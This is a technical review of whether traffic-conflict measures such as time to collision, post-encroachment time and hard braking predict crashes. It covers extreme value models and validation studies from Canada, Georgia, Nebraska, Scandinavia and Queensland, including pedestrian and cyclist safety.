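Analysts can use *extreme value theory* to predict crash numbers without crash records. They fit a curve to the most dangerous encounters on record and extend it to the point where a collision would occur. Hydrologists use the same branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements. *NsBM-GAT* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, credits Songchitruksa and Tarko with the first concrete model of this kind for traffic.

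In the *peaks-over-threshold* version, the analyst keeps all encounters beyond a threshold. Suppose these are encounters with a PET below 2 seconds, and let $y = 2 - \mathrm{PET}$ be the excess, so that an encounter with a PET of 1.5 seconds has an excess of 0.5. If the threshold is strict enough, the excess approximately follows a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

$$P(Y > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}, \quad \text{or } e^{-y/\sigma} \text{ if } \xi = 0.$$

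The scale $\sigma$ describes how spread out the values are, and the shape $\xi$ describes how quickly the tail of the distribution thins out. The model counts a PET of zero as a crash, which means an excess of 2 seconds. With a scale of 0.5 seconds and a shape of −0.1, the probability that a conflict is a crash is

$$\left(1 - \frac{0.1 \times 2}{0.5}\right)^{10} = 0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%.$$

A junction with 1,000 such conflicts a year can therefore expect about 6 crashes. The table repeats the calculation for other shapes.

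| Shape $\xi$ | Conflicts with PET below 1 s | Conflicts with PET below 0.5 s | Predicted crashes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 135 | 50 | 18 |
| −0.1 | 107 | 28 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 78 | 10 | 0.3 |
| −0.25 | 63 | 4 | 0 |

From the first row to the last, the number of conflicts below 1 second roughly halves, but predicted crashes fall from 18 a year to none. With a negative shape, the excess has an upper limit of $\sigma/|\xi|$. For a shape of −0.25, that limit is exactly 2 seconds, so the model gives a crash zero probability. The prediction depends almost entirely on the far end of the curve, where there is the least data.

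The shape is also hard to estimate. For a true value of −0.1, its standard error is roughly $0.9/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ conflicts. If a few weeks of observation yield 100 conflicts, the standard error is 0.09 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.08, which includes every row of the table. In a real fit, the scale changes along with the shape and offsets part of the difference, but the predicted number of crashes remains very uncertain.

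Measurement error also affects crash predictions. If a camera system adds 0.3 seconds to every PET, as the one in Kansas roughly did, an analyst would find only 539 conflicts below 2 seconds at the junction with 6 expected crashes, and would predict about 2 crashes.

The choice of threshold also adds uncertainty. A lenient threshold includes ordinary encounters that don't fit the distribution, and a strict one leaves too little data. Analysts usually plot the estimated parameters for a range of thresholds and pick a threshold where the estimates are stable. The *block maxima* version avoids the threshold by taking the most dangerous value from each fixed period, such as ten minutes, but the analyst has to choose the length of the period.

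Both versions assume that crashes lie on the same curve as near misses, which fits Güttinger's first model. If crashes mostly happen to drivers who never react, they belong to a different population, and even a perfect fit to the near misses would not predict them.

### A recent application in Leeds

Liu and colleagues used the peaks-over-threshold version for the five Leeds junctions. They fitted the distribution to the lowest TTC of each simulated conflict and compared the predicted crashes with police records from 2021 to 2023. Conflicts from the rule-based drivers gave predictions that were either zero or statistically invalid. With the drivers that had learned from real traffic, all five predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the recorded crash rates, and the junction with the most predicted crashes also had the most recorded crashes.

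This is far better than the 47,304 crashes a year from the simulated collisions, and it required no crash records. But the intervals are wide because the police recorded only 17 crashes at the five junctions in three years. For a junction with one crash a year, any estimate from 0.21 to 2.92 falls within the interval. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals.

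The predictions also depend heavily on how the researchers handled the five repeats of each simulated hour. All five junctions were within the intervals when they fitted a separate curve to each repeat and averaged the five predictions. When they pooled the conflicts and fitted one curve, only three junctions were within the intervals, and the prediction for junction b fell from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. At junction c, the separate fits gave shape parameters from −0.42 to −0.04. With such a spread, the repeat with the longest tail can account for nearly all of the average.

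There may also be an error in the scaling. The printed formula multiplies the probability that a conflict is a crash by the number of hours in a year, but leaves out the number of conflicts per hour. With the printed parameters for junction d, each conflict has about a 0.35% chance of being a crash. Even one conflict in the five simulated hours would then mean about 6 crashes a year, and fitting a curve takes many more conflicts than one, yet the paper gives 2.11 crashes. Unless the parameters are misprinted, the predicted totals seem too low, and their closeness to the police records is partly luck. Treating every hour of the year like the weekday morning peak pushes the totals up.

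Some applications do not check the metric against crash records. In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) applied the block maxima version to 28 sites along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. They report scores between 0.75 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But they define the "crash occurrence risk" that their model predicts as the probability that TTC falls below a critical threshold. A good score therefore shows that the model can predict a low TTC, but it is still an assumption that a low TTC on that road leads to crashes.

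## Do conflict counts predict crashes between motor vehicles?

Junctions with more conflicts usually have more crashes. A 2018 review, *In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users*, lists five studies that compare metrics based on time to collision (TTC) with crash records, and all five found a strong correlation. Most of the seven studies of post-encroachment time (PET) also found one. The studies differ too much in method, number of sites and length of observation to show which metric is more valid.

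A correlation alone proves little, because busy junctions have more conflicts and more crashes. In 1982, Güttinger proposed a stricter standard, which the review cites. Conflicts should be more closely related to crashes than traffic volume is, and should also do better than the local residents' own opinion of how safe the place is. A simple model shows what a conflict count could add to a traffic count. If $V$ is the traffic volume and $C$ the number of conflicts,

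$$\text{expected crashes} = a\,V^b\,C^c.$$

If $c$ is 0, filming conflicts does not help predict crashes in a city that already counts its traffic. If $c$ is 0.5 and two junctions have equal traffic, the one with twice as many conflicts should have, on average, $2^{0.5} \approx 1.4$ times as many crashes.

### Which conflicts to count

The first studies were mostly about how to define a conflict. Allen and colleagues filmed collisions and conflicts and concluded that braking, the usual sign of a conflict at the time, did not adequately define one. They found that at least two of seven alternatives explained crashes better, though braking is easy to improve on because drivers brake for many harmless reasons.

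*The development of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, a British thesis, divided both conflicts and crashes by the number of vehicles to account for traffic volume. Across eight T-junctions, the two rates had a rank correlation of 0.79. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the junctions in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. This result excludes rear-end conflicts, which were very common but led to few reported injury crashes.

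The reason for excluding them is sensible, but the choice gives a researcher another chance to find a correlation. The correlation of 0.79 is based on only eight junctions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.96. Shared errors in the vehicle counts may also have raised the correlation.

### Simulated conflicts at 83 Canadian junctions

The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) describes software that finds conflicts in simulated traffic, and includes a much larger test. The researchers modelled 83 four-arm signalled junctions in British Columbia and simulated the morning peak hour five times at each. They counted encounters with a TTC of up to 1.5 seconds and a PET of up to 5 seconds, and compared these counts with at least three years of insurance claims for crashes between motor vehicles.

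| Type | Simulated conflicts per hour | Crashes per year | Rank correlation of crashes with conflicts | Rank correlation of crashes with daily traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56.4 | 38.2 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Rear-end | 53.1 | 25.8 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Lane change | 3.1 | 4.8 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Crossing paths | 0.1 | 7.6 | Too few conflicts | 0.50 |

Daily traffic was much better than conflicts at predicting how the junctions ranked by crashes. In regression models, conflicts explained at most 41% of the variation in crashes, while the traffic on the two roads explained 68%.

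The researchers then calculated how many crashes and conflicts would be normal for each junction's traffic volume. They found 20 junctions with well above the normal number of crashes and 12 with well above the normal number of conflicts. Only one junction was in both groups, while two random groups of those sizes would share about three. The researchers also ranked the junctions by how far they exceeded the normal values. The rank correlation between excess crashes and excess conflicts was 0.001 when they used ratios and 0.033 when they used differences, so $c$ in the model above was close to zero.

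Random variation in crash counts can't explain this. An average junction had about 115 crashes in three years, so its count would vary by only about 9% by chance. A better explanation is that the simulation covered only the morning peak hour, which carries 5% of daily traffic at some junctions and about 2% at others.

The simulation also could not reproduce local hazards. The researchers used default settings for how drivers follow one another, left out lorries and pedestrians, and had only schematic drawings for 64 of the junctions. If a hedge hid oncoming cars at one of two otherwise identical junctions, the simulation would produce about the same number of conflicts at both. Traffic volume alone explained 75% of the variation in simulated conflicts, so the conflict counts could add little information beyond volume. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this kind of simulation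 than against counting conflicts on real roads.

Crossing conflicts are nearly absent for a related reason. When the researchers let turning drivers accept gaps of 3 seconds in oncoming traffic, many simulated cars crashed, so they raised the minimum gap to 5 seconds. This prevented most of the crashes but probably also most of the near misses.

A later summary, the Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, gives a ratio of about 20,000 conflicts per crash and says that it varies by type. If a day has 25 times the traffic and conflicts of the peak hour, the averages in the table suggest about 19,000 rear-end conflicts per rear-end crash, 6,000 lane-change conflicts per lane-change crash, and 100 crossing conflicts per crossing crash. Applying one ratio to all conflicts would therefore greatly underestimate crossing crashes, which are often the most severe.

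### Different simulators and thresholds

The number of simulated conflicts also depends on the software. The Federal Highway Administration report shows 85, 271, 427 and 2,178 conflicts from four simulators for the same junction and morning peak. A threshold or conversion ratio from one simulator is therefore not valid for another.

Even within one simulator, changing the threshold can reverse a comparison. The researchers simulated two motorway interchange designs in heavy traffic, a conventional diamond with two junctions on the surface street and a design that combines them into one. The table gives the average number of conflicts per run.

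| TTC threshold | Diamond | Single junction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 140.7 | 117.2 |
| 1.0 s | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 s | 0.6 | 3.4 |

The diamond looks more dangerous than the single junction at the 1.5-second threshold but less dangerous at the two stricter thresholds. All three differences are statistically significant, so more simulation runs would not resolve the disagreement.

Earlier research suggested that replacing a rural crossroads with two offset T-junctions would reduce crashes by 20 to 30%. In the simulation, the change increased conflicts by 63% in medium traffic (from 3.5 to 5.7 per run) and 98% in heavy traffic (from 4.4 to 8.7). These counts are small, and all the conflicts at the offset T-junctions were rear-end or lane-change conflicts, which tend to be milder. Even so, choosing the design with fewer total conflicts would have meant keeping the crossroads, where more crashes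 were expected.

### Left turns and the one-second threshold

Studies of filmed traffic give better results for drivers who turn across oncoming vehicles. *Methods To evaluate the effectiveness of certain surrogate measures to assess safety* (Peesapati, 2014) used video from 18 signalled junctions in the US state of Georgia. The PET threshold had to be as low as 1 second, rather than the usual 3 seconds, to identify the junctions with many left-turn crashes. A related paper, *Evaluation of postencroachment time as surrogate for opposing left-turn crashes* (2013), compared three versions of PET with crash history and also got the best results at a threshold as low as 1 second.

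A 3-second threshold probably does worse because turning 3 seconds ahead of an oncoming car is ordinary driving, so it mostly counts traffic.

Paul and Ghosh (2020), in *Post encroachment time threshold identification for right-turn related crashes at unsignalized intersections*, found the same value under very different conditions. They studied ten junctions without signals on four-lane highways around Delhi, where many types of vehicle share the road, traffic drives on the left and right turns cross the oncoming lanes. They correlated conflicts with right-turn crashes at each threshold, for all vehicles together and for each type, and the 1-second threshold gave the best correlation. Ranking the junctions by PET and by crashes led to the same threshold, but this is not independent confirmation because it uses the same junctions and crashes.

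Samples this small give imprecise estimates. If 18 junctions show a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. With ten junctions and the same correlation, it runs from just below 0 to about 0.9. Both teams also picked the best of several thresholds, which inflates the reported correlation.

Peesapati also describes a case where PET helped find errors in the crash records. Checking records this way is useful, but it can bias a validation study. If analysts recheck the records only where PET and crashes don't match, they will correct errors that weaken the correlation and leave errors that strengthen it.

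*Can post encroachment time substitute intersection characteristics in crash prediction models?* (2018) reports that a model with PET and traffic volume predicted left-turn crashes better than one with PET alone. Adding sight distance, gradient and other junction features improved the predictions only slightly, possibly because PET already reflects their effects. For example, drivers who can't see far enough will misjudge more gaps, which will produce more low PETs.

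That would be an advantage over the Canadian simulation, which could not reproduce such effects. But comparing PET alone with PET and volume only shows what volume adds. A city that already has traffic counts needs to know what PET adds to them, which requires comparing volume alone with volume and PET.

PET also suits right-angle collisions. In *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, researchers used a mobile laboratory from Purdue University to record eight hours of traffic at each of several signalled junctions. They wanted to avoid assuming that every conflict has the same risk of becoming a crash, whatever the location. According to the 2018 review, researchers who used extreme value theory in this type of study concentrated on developing the method and called for more research before anyone relied on the results.

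### Crashes and near misses in Nebraska

Khattak, Dzawu and Zhao (2026) studied signals whose flashing arrow allows drivers to turn left after giving way (*Guidance for Left-Turn Flashing Yellow Arrow (FYA) Implementation in Nebraska*). They analysed 3,945 left-turn crashes at 324 junctions in Lincoln and Omaha from 2015 to 2024. Separately, they measured PET for 613 completed left turns at 43 junctions in Lincoln.

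One in five of those turns had a PET below 1 second, while each junction had about 1.2 crashes per year. If drivers at a junction make 500 such turns a day, 100 of them will have a PET below 1 second, which works out to about 30,000 such turns for every crash. Nearly all the turns flagged at even this strict threshold therefore end safely.

Khattak and colleagues class a junction as high-risk if more than 25% of its turns have a PET below 1 second, and as low-risk if fewer than 10% do. By this rule, 11 of the 43 junctions are high-risk and 14 are low-risk. But the junctions average only 14 turns each (613 in total), and at a junction with 14 turns, four with a PET below 1 second are enough for the high-risk label. If every junction had 14 turns and the same true share of 20%, about 30% of the junctions would count as high-risk and 20% as low-risk by chance alone. The actual figures, 26% and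 33%, are not far from that.

Exposure also plays a part. The high-risk junctions averaged 692 oncoming vehicles per hour, compared with 443 at the low-risk ones. In the crash model, crashes were about 70% more frequent where the product of turning and oncoming traffic was high in both directions.

The crash and PET results can be roughly compared for the timing of the green arrow, which comes either before the main green phase ("lead") or after it ("lag"). With five unusual junctions excluded, Khattak and colleagues found that crashes fell by 15% after installation at junctions with a lagging arrow and hardly changed at those with a leading arrow. The PET results, if anything, suggest the opposite, since 7 of the 11 junctions with the worst PETs had a lagging arrow, compared with 6 of the 14 with the best. But this difference could easily be chance, and the crash result includes Omaha. A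 direct test would compare crashes and PET at the same 43 junctions, with far more than 14 turns at each.

Weather complicates the use of a fixed threshold. In the report's regression, PETs were shorter in clear weather than in bad weather, by about 0.2 seconds for cars and about 1.2 seconds for large vehicles. A camera would therefore record more PETs below the threshold in clear weather, even if a wet road made each turn more dangerous.

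### The conflict index

Alhajyaseen's conflict index combines PET with the energy of a possible collision. *The Utilization of Kinetic Energy for the Safety Assessment of Intersections* (Alhajyaseen, Asano and Nakamura, 2013) suggested using such an index to decide which sites to improve first. The 2015 paper on the index, *The integration of conflict probability and severity*, argues that none of PET, TTC and speed represents both the probability and the severity of a crash.

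This argument supports the form of the index, but not its accuracy. One reason the paper gives for using the index is that crash records are often missing or poor, but without good records nobody can check the index against them. Where good records exist, crash counts are the wrong comparison. If two junctions each have five crashes a year, but vehicles travel twice as fast at one of them, the index should rank that one higher. A fair test would check whether the index predicts the number of serious injuries, or crashes weighted by severity, better than PET and traffic volume do.

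### Hard braking on 165,000 road segments

Cameras cover only a few junctions, but connected cars can report hard braking on almost every road. The 2018 review found no validation studies of metrics based on deceleration, although it excluded studies that collected data in moving vehicles. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) has since compared hard braking with about 1.7 million police-reported crashes on roughly 165,000 road segments in California and Virginia.

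The braking data come from cars that use Google's Android Auto for navigation. An event counts as hard braking if deceleration exceeds a threshold, whose value the paper doesn't give. The crash records cover ten years. For each segment, the researchers multiplied traffic volume by length and by the number of years to get the distance driven, then fitted a standard regression model for crash counts. With $h$ as the number of hard-braking events per mile, the model has the form

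$$\text{expected crashes} = \text{distance driven} \times h^c \times \text{other factors}.$$

The other factors include road type, the number of lanes and whether there is a ramp. The model already accounts for traffic volume, so $c$ shows what hard braking adds.

| State | Estimate of $c$ | Extra crashes if hard braking doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 0.23 | 17% |
| California | 0.02 | 1.4% |

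Both estimates are statistically significant, but with so many segments even a tiny effect can be significant. The effect in California is too small to be of much practical use. (The percentages are based on the assumption that the model uses natural logarithms. With base-10 logarithms, both would be smaller.) Li and colleagues suggest that traffic conditions, road design and driving habits may explain the difference between the states. An analyst can't use one state's value in another.

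The paper's case study shows how little the braking rate contributes to expected crashes in the fitted model for California. Where two busy freeways merge in the San Francisco Bay Area, there were more than 80 crashes in ten years, and cars brake hard over 70 times as often as on an average Californian freeway. With $c = 0.02$, a braking rate 70 times as high raises expected crashes by only 9%, whereas the presence of a ramp multiplies them by about 3.5.

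The study also doesn't test whether hard braking predicts later crashes, because the crashes came first. They happened over the previous ten years, while the braking data are recent (the paper shows September 2025). The study shows that roads with a bad crash record now have more hard braking. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this timing limits the relation to factors that stay stable over time, such as road layout. They also report no test on road segments left out of the fit, and don't show how much accuracy the model would lose without hard braking.

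Hard-braking events can still draw attention to roads with no crash record yet, because 18 times as many segments in the paper's data have hard-braking events as have crashes. The researchers could check in a few years whether those roads have had more crashes.

### What conflicts add to a traffic count

TTC and PET are the most widely used metrics at junctions, according to *A systematic review of traffic conflict-based safety measures*, which covers 386 studies from 2010 to 2019. The evidence that they predict crashes covers fewer situations than they are used in. It is most encouraging for PETs below 1 second in turns across oncoming traffic, but the studies that support this threshold cover only 28 junctions in Georgia and India. Traffic volume predicted rear-end crashes much better than simulated TTC conflicts did.

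The evidence is weakest on how much conflict counts improve on traffic volume as a predictor of crashes. The improvement was about zero in the Canadian simulation. For hard braking, it was modest in Virginia and tiny in California. For PET, the Georgia studies suggest that filmed conflicts reflect features of a junction that a traffic count misses. This is a good reason to expect some improvement, but it doesn't show how much.

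Prediction also requires a test at new sites, because a regression usually predicts less accurately there than at the sites used to fit it. For example, researchers with data from 80 junctions could use 40 of them to fit two models, one with traffic volume alone and one with volume and conflicts, and then compare the models' errors in predicting crashes at the other 40. The Canadian researchers and Li and colleagues instead evaluated their models at the same sites they had used to fit them.

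The studies in Georgia and India both found a threshold of 1 second, which comes closer to an independent check because the second study used new sites. The match could still be luck, since two teams picking at random from the same five thresholds would agree one time in five. The Leeds predictions by Liu and colleagues used no crash records, but they cover only five junctions.

A 1985 study by Migletz, Glauz and Bauer was more favourable. According to the 2018 review, it reported that conflicts estimated the expected number of crashes at least as well as past crash records did. Past crash records are hard to match because they reflect a site's particular hazards as well as its traffic.

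Before-and-after comparisons are also encouraging. Where engineers in Kentucky added a separate signal phase for left turns, conflicts fell by 81% and crashes by 85%. Where they extended the green phase at high-speed junctions, conflicts fell by 62% and crashes by 54%. *Review traffic conflicts technique studies* (1979) describes another evaluation, which found that conflicts fell by 10 to 14% and crashes by 17%, but called for larger samples. In all three cases, conflicts and crashes changed in the same direction and by roughly the same amount. But a separate left-turn phase removes most encounters between turning and oncoming vehicles, so a simple count of those encounters might have predicted the improvement just as well. Regression to the mean may also account for part of the fall in crashes.

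## Do the metrics predict injuries to pedestrians and cyclists?

Researchers have compared minimum time to collision (TTC) and post-encroachment time (PET) with crash records more often than any other metrics. Neither measures how badly a collision would injure someone. The 2018 review by Johnsson, Laureshyn and De Ceunynck, *In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users*, found that no existing metric covers everything that matters in an encounter with a pedestrian or cyclist: how it began, what the road users did to avoid a collision, and how severe the injuries could have been.

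The metrics that include injury have hardly been checked. Johnsson gives these counts from the review, which covers publications up to 2015:

| Metric | Includes injury risk | Validation studies | Of these, with pedestrians or cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum TTC and relatives | No | 3 | 2 |
| PET and relatives | No | 7 | 1 |
| Swedish conflict technique | No | 3 | 3 |
| Conflict index | Yes | 1 | 0 |
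| Extended delta-v | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian risk index | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The last column makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In two of the TTC studies, only 4.6% of the critical events involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The only PET study with pedestrians, by Lord in 1996, found no correlation between its version of PET and crashes, and dropped the metric. No study focused on cyclists.

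The Swedish technique has the best record for vulnerable road users, since all three studies found a significant relationship with crashes. But trained observers at the roadside estimated the TTC and speed at the start of the evasive action, so the result may not apply to software that calculates minimum TTC from video.

### Three weeks of video at 26 junctions

The European research project InDeV set out to fill this gap. Its researchers filmed 26 signalled junctions in Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Spain and Sweden for at least three weeks each. They studied cars turning across the path of cyclists or pedestrians who had a green light at the same time, and planned to compare the number of critical encounters with the number of injury crashes.

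In records from two large Swedish cities, more than 60% of severe injuries to pedestrians and cyclists came from falls and other crashes with nobody else involved. A metric that measures encounters between road users cannot predict these injuries, however accurate it is.

The first obstacle was that most of the filmed junctions had no recorded crashes or only one of each type, so the researchers added similar junctions in each country and used a statistical model to estimate how many crashes to expect from the traffic. An early report on the project, *Exploration of a method to validate surrogate safety measures* (Laureshyn, Johnsson and colleagues, 2017), found only seven relevant crashes at 50 Danish junctions in five years. It cites a recommendation to use at least 700 junctions when adjusting such a model to crash numbers this low.

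The table gives the final records, mostly for 2009 to 2016. The last column is the model's estimate of the number of crashes between cyclists and right-turning vehicles in each country relative to Sweden, given the same traffic.

| Country | Junctions | Cyclist crashes | Pedestrian crashes | Modelled crashes relative to Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 50 | 4 | 8 | 0.08 |
| Denmark | 50 | 13 | 3 | 0.06 |
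| Norway | 79 | 21 | 6 | 0.54 |
| Poland | 50 | 2 | 13 | 0.19 |
| Spain | 27 | 28 | 3 | Not given |
| Sweden | 36 | 52 | 4 | 1.00 |

The crash records make a Danish junction look about 17 times as safe as a Swedish one with the same traffic. Sweden has some of the safest roads in Europe, so a more likely explanation is that its records include a much larger share of the crashes that happen. Countries also define injury crashes differently, and Dutch records were practically unavailable. Johnsson concluded that comparing all the countries was impossible.

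The second obstacle was counting the critical encounters. For one day at each junction, the researchers recorded every encounter and measured its TTC and PET. For the full three weeks, observers picked out only the encounters that looked risky, using software that skipped empty stretches of video. The researchers planned to use the one-day data for mild encounters and the three-week data for severe ones, assuming the two would agree above some level of severity.

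The one-day measurements did not match the observers' counts from video at the 15 junctions with both kinds of data. The measurements gave 1.4 encounters a day with a minimum TTC below 1 second. At that rate, the 355 days of video should have contained about 500 such encounters, but the observers identified only about 70. The gap was wider for PET, and an expert review suggested that the metrics had produced false alarms. The researchers had no way to merge the two datasets, so they lost most of the benefit of filming for three weeks.

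*Evaluating the reliability of automatically generated pedestrian and bicycle crash surrogates* (2023) tested which automatic measures predict the conflicts that people confirm at 15 junctions in Pennsylvania. The useful measures differed between pedestrians and cyclists. Better agreement with people would reduce false alarms, but it would not show whether the confirmed conflicts predict injuries.

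### Nine Scandinavian junctions

Johnsson then tried a smaller comparison of nine junctions in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, using only the one-day data on cyclists. The expected number of crashes at each junction came from a model based on traffic volume, adjusted using the junction's own crash record. Johnsson left out pedestrians because the three countries had recorded only 13 pedestrian crashes in total.

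The thesis labels its results as R-squared, but one of them is negative, and the site data show that they are ordinary correlation coefficients. The last column of this table gives the correlations with crashes, recalculated from the figures that the thesis prints for each junction.

| Count per day | Correlation with encounters | Correlation with crashes, as printed | Correlation with crashes, recalculated |
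|---|---|---|---|
| All encounters | – | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Minimum TTC below 4 s | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Minimum TTC below 3 s | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Minimum TTC below 1.5 s | −0.21 | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| PET below 5 s | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| PET below 2 s | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| PET below 1 s | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.16 |

According to Johnsson's reading of the printed values, a count of all encounters predicts crashes about as well as any of the metrics. Stricter thresholds should in theory single out the encounters closest to a crash, but they make the metrics' predictions worse. Both metrics seem to predict crashes mainly because they track how often cars and cyclists meet.

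With the recalculated values, minimum TTC now does better than encounters at thresholds of 3 and 4 seconds, but PET still doesn't. The site figures reproduce the printed correlations with encounters, so the error is probably either in the crash estimates or in the correlations calculated from them. The thesis doesn't contain enough information to tell which.

Neither version is strong evidence. Two Swedish junctions account for about three quarters of the expected crashes, so they largely determine every correlation. The crash estimates also depend on traffic volume, so they would tend to correlate with the number of encounters, which also rises with traffic. At the strictest TTC threshold, most junctions had only one to three critical encounters a day, so chance alone could explain why the correlation vanished.

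Johnsson also compared the three countries by conflicts per encounter. Minimum TTC fell below 3 seconds in 9% of encounters in Denmark, 16% in Norway and 17% in Sweden. This matches the crash model, in which Denmark is much safer than Norway and Sweden, which are about equal. PET gave the opposite order, with values below 1 second in 31% of Danish encounters and 7% of Swedish ones. But if the Danish police record a smaller share of crashes, as the European comparison suggests, part of Denmark's advantage in the crash model isn't real.

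### Danish lanes and Dutch crossings

The other test was of relative validity, which requires only that a metric identify the safer of two designs. Johnsson compared three Danish junctions, where a painted cycle lane runs straight through, with three Dutch ones, where a separate cycle track crosses the side road further back. Earlier research suggests that the separate crossings are less safe, though the evidence is not strong. Cars also turned faster at the Dutch junctions, and there is much stronger evidence that speed is dangerous. A valid metric should therefore flag a larger share of the Dutch encounters.

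| Share of encounters | Danish junctions | Dutch junctions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum TTC up to 3 s | 8% | 29% | 0.01 |
| Minimum TTC up to 1.5 s | 1% | 3% | 0.13 |
| PET up to 2 s | 85% | 71% | 0.04 |
| PET up to 1 s | 29% | 18% | 0.03 |

Minimum TTC passed and PET failed. One possible reason is that PET is low when a driver passes close behind a cyclist, even if the driver is turning slowly and there is little danger.

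Minimum TTC's apparent second success isn't independent of its first, because both tests use the same measurements from the same three Danish junctions. If something unrelated to safety lowered the Danish TTC counts, minimum TTC would have passed both tests for that reason.

The cameras are one possible explanation. In a later chapter, Johnsson points out that the cameras at two of the three Danish junctions show much less of the approach road. A shorter view leaves less time to observe a collision course. Only 14% and 8% of encounters at those two junctions had a finite TTC at any point, compared with 35% at the third, which is close to the lowest Dutch figure of 36%.

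That later chapter also tests a metric closer to the Swedish technique. An algorithm compares each road user's path with the paths of people who met nobody, takes the first clear difference as the start of an evasive action, and calculates the TTC just before that moment. The share of right-turn encounters with a predicted collision was again lower in Denmark (8%) than in the Netherlands (17%). But the average TTC of those encounters was shorter in Denmark, at 1.3 to 1.7 seconds compared with 2.3 to 2.5, so the Danish ones look more severe. Whether this metric passes the test therefore depends on whether the analyst counts the encounters or compares their severity. The algorithm also gave no usable result in 19% of all encounters, often because one road user was already reacting to somebody else when the other came into view.

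### Safety in numbers

Crashes with cyclists usually rise more slowly than the number of cyclists. This effect is called *safety in numbers*. Laureshyn and colleagues take the following typical values from an earlier review, with $M$ as the number of motor vehicles a day and $B$ as the number of bicycles:

$$\text{expected cyclist crashes} = k\,M^{0.5}B^{0.43}.$$

The constant $k$ depends on the place. If the number of cyclists doubles, crashes rise by 35%, and the risk to each cyclist falls by about a third. The pattern for pedestrians is similar, with an exponent of 0.51.

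This makes it harder to judge a metric, because both the number of conflicts and the number of encounters can grow at a different rate from crashes. Johnsson shows how much depends on what counts as an encounter. Suppose two cars are waiting to turn while three cyclists ride past:

- If every car meets every cyclist, there are six encounters.
- If only the front car counts, because the second can't reach the cyclists, there are three.
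- If the cyclists also count as one group, because the car has already stopped for the first of them, there is one.

At four Scandinavian junctions, Johnsson counted encounters with right-turning vehicles in all three ways. When the number of cyclists doubled, the first count rose by a factor of about 2.5, the second by 2.1 and the third by only 1.6. The third count therefore has a safety-in-numbers effect of its own. Treating a group as one also fits the injury data, since only 20 of 2,985 Swedish junction crashes between cyclists and motor vehicles injured more than one person.

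If two junctions have the same motor traffic but the second has four times as many cyclists, the second should have 1.8 times as many crashes by the formula above. By the first way of counting, it has about six times as many encounters, so each encounter appears 70% less dangerous. By the third, it has 2.4 times as many, so each appears only 25% less dangerous. The same metric, flagging a fixed share of encounters, would therefore look badly wrong with the first way of counting and only slightly wrong with the third.

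Johnsson also fitted a crash model to the third kind of encounter and found an exponent of 0.90. An exponent of 1 would mean that every encounter carries the same risk. If the true value is close to 1, cyclists are safer in numbers largely because they shield one another. But the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 1.36, and Johnsson had to estimate the encounters at most of the 166 junctions from traffic counts. This explanation is plausible but still needs to be tested with observed encounters.

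### Newer studies of pedestrian crashes

Since then, most work on this question has used extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the closest near misses to collisions. The results are more favourable than Johnsson's, at least for the total number of crashes at a few well-filmed sites.

*Pedestrian crash risk analysis using extreme value models* (Ankunda, Ali and Mohanty, 2024) estimated crash risk from 11 hours of video at one busy crossing in India, and the estimates agreed reasonably well with the site's crash history. PET worked better than gap time, which gives PET some support after its poor results in Scandinavia. Pedestrians who crossed in groups had a lower risk, which is consistent with the shielding explanation.

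Three other studies come from signalled junctions in Queensland, Australia. In *Revisiting the hybrid approach of anomaly detection and extreme value theory*, Hussain, Ali and colleagues (2024) report that earlier models of this kind were inaccurate and highly uncertain. They suspected that analysts were picking the wrong encounters as extremes, so they selected them with software that detects unusual data points. At three junctions in Brisbane, this brought the predictions much closer to the recorded pedestrian crashes and narrowed the confidence intervals.

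Nazir, Ali and Haque (2024) tested the other likely cause in *Effects of sample size on pedestrian crash risk estimation from traffic conflicts*. They drew ten smaller samples from 144 hours of video at three Brisbane junctions and found that too little data can make predictions poor and very uncertain. Hussain and colleagues also had 144 hours of video, from three junctions each filmed for 12 hours a day over four days, so the two studies may well share their recordings.

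The third Queensland study goes furthest towards predicting *injuries*. Sahu and co-authors identified conflicts by evasive behaviour instead of a fixed PET threshold, and added the vehicle's impact speed as a measure of severity. Their estimates of total and severe pedestrian crashes, based on 72 hours of video from three junctions, came close to the historical records. The 2018 review had found this combination missing, and the result is the most encouraging so far for a metric that includes injury. The method now needs testing at many more junctions, because a model can match the total at three junctions but still fail to identify the most dangerous of thirty.

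Sensors on automated vehicles can cover more ground than fixed cameras. Singh, Ali and Haque (2024), in *A Bayesian extreme value theory modelling framework to assess corridor-wide pedestrian safety*, used recordings from such sensors on a main road in Miami and obtained reasonable estimates of past pedestrian crashes. The block maxima version of the model was more accurate there, but the peaks-over-threshold version did better in Brisbane and India. An analyst at a new site therefore can't know in advance which version to trust, and the two may give different estimates.

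Where close encounters are normal, their number can be a poor predictor of crashes. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* counted every encounter with a PET below 5 seconds in two hours of peak traffic at nine junctions in Dhaka, Bangladesh. One junction had 29,744 such encounters, and four pedestrian crashes were recorded there in five years. Another had only 8,662 encounters but eight crashes.

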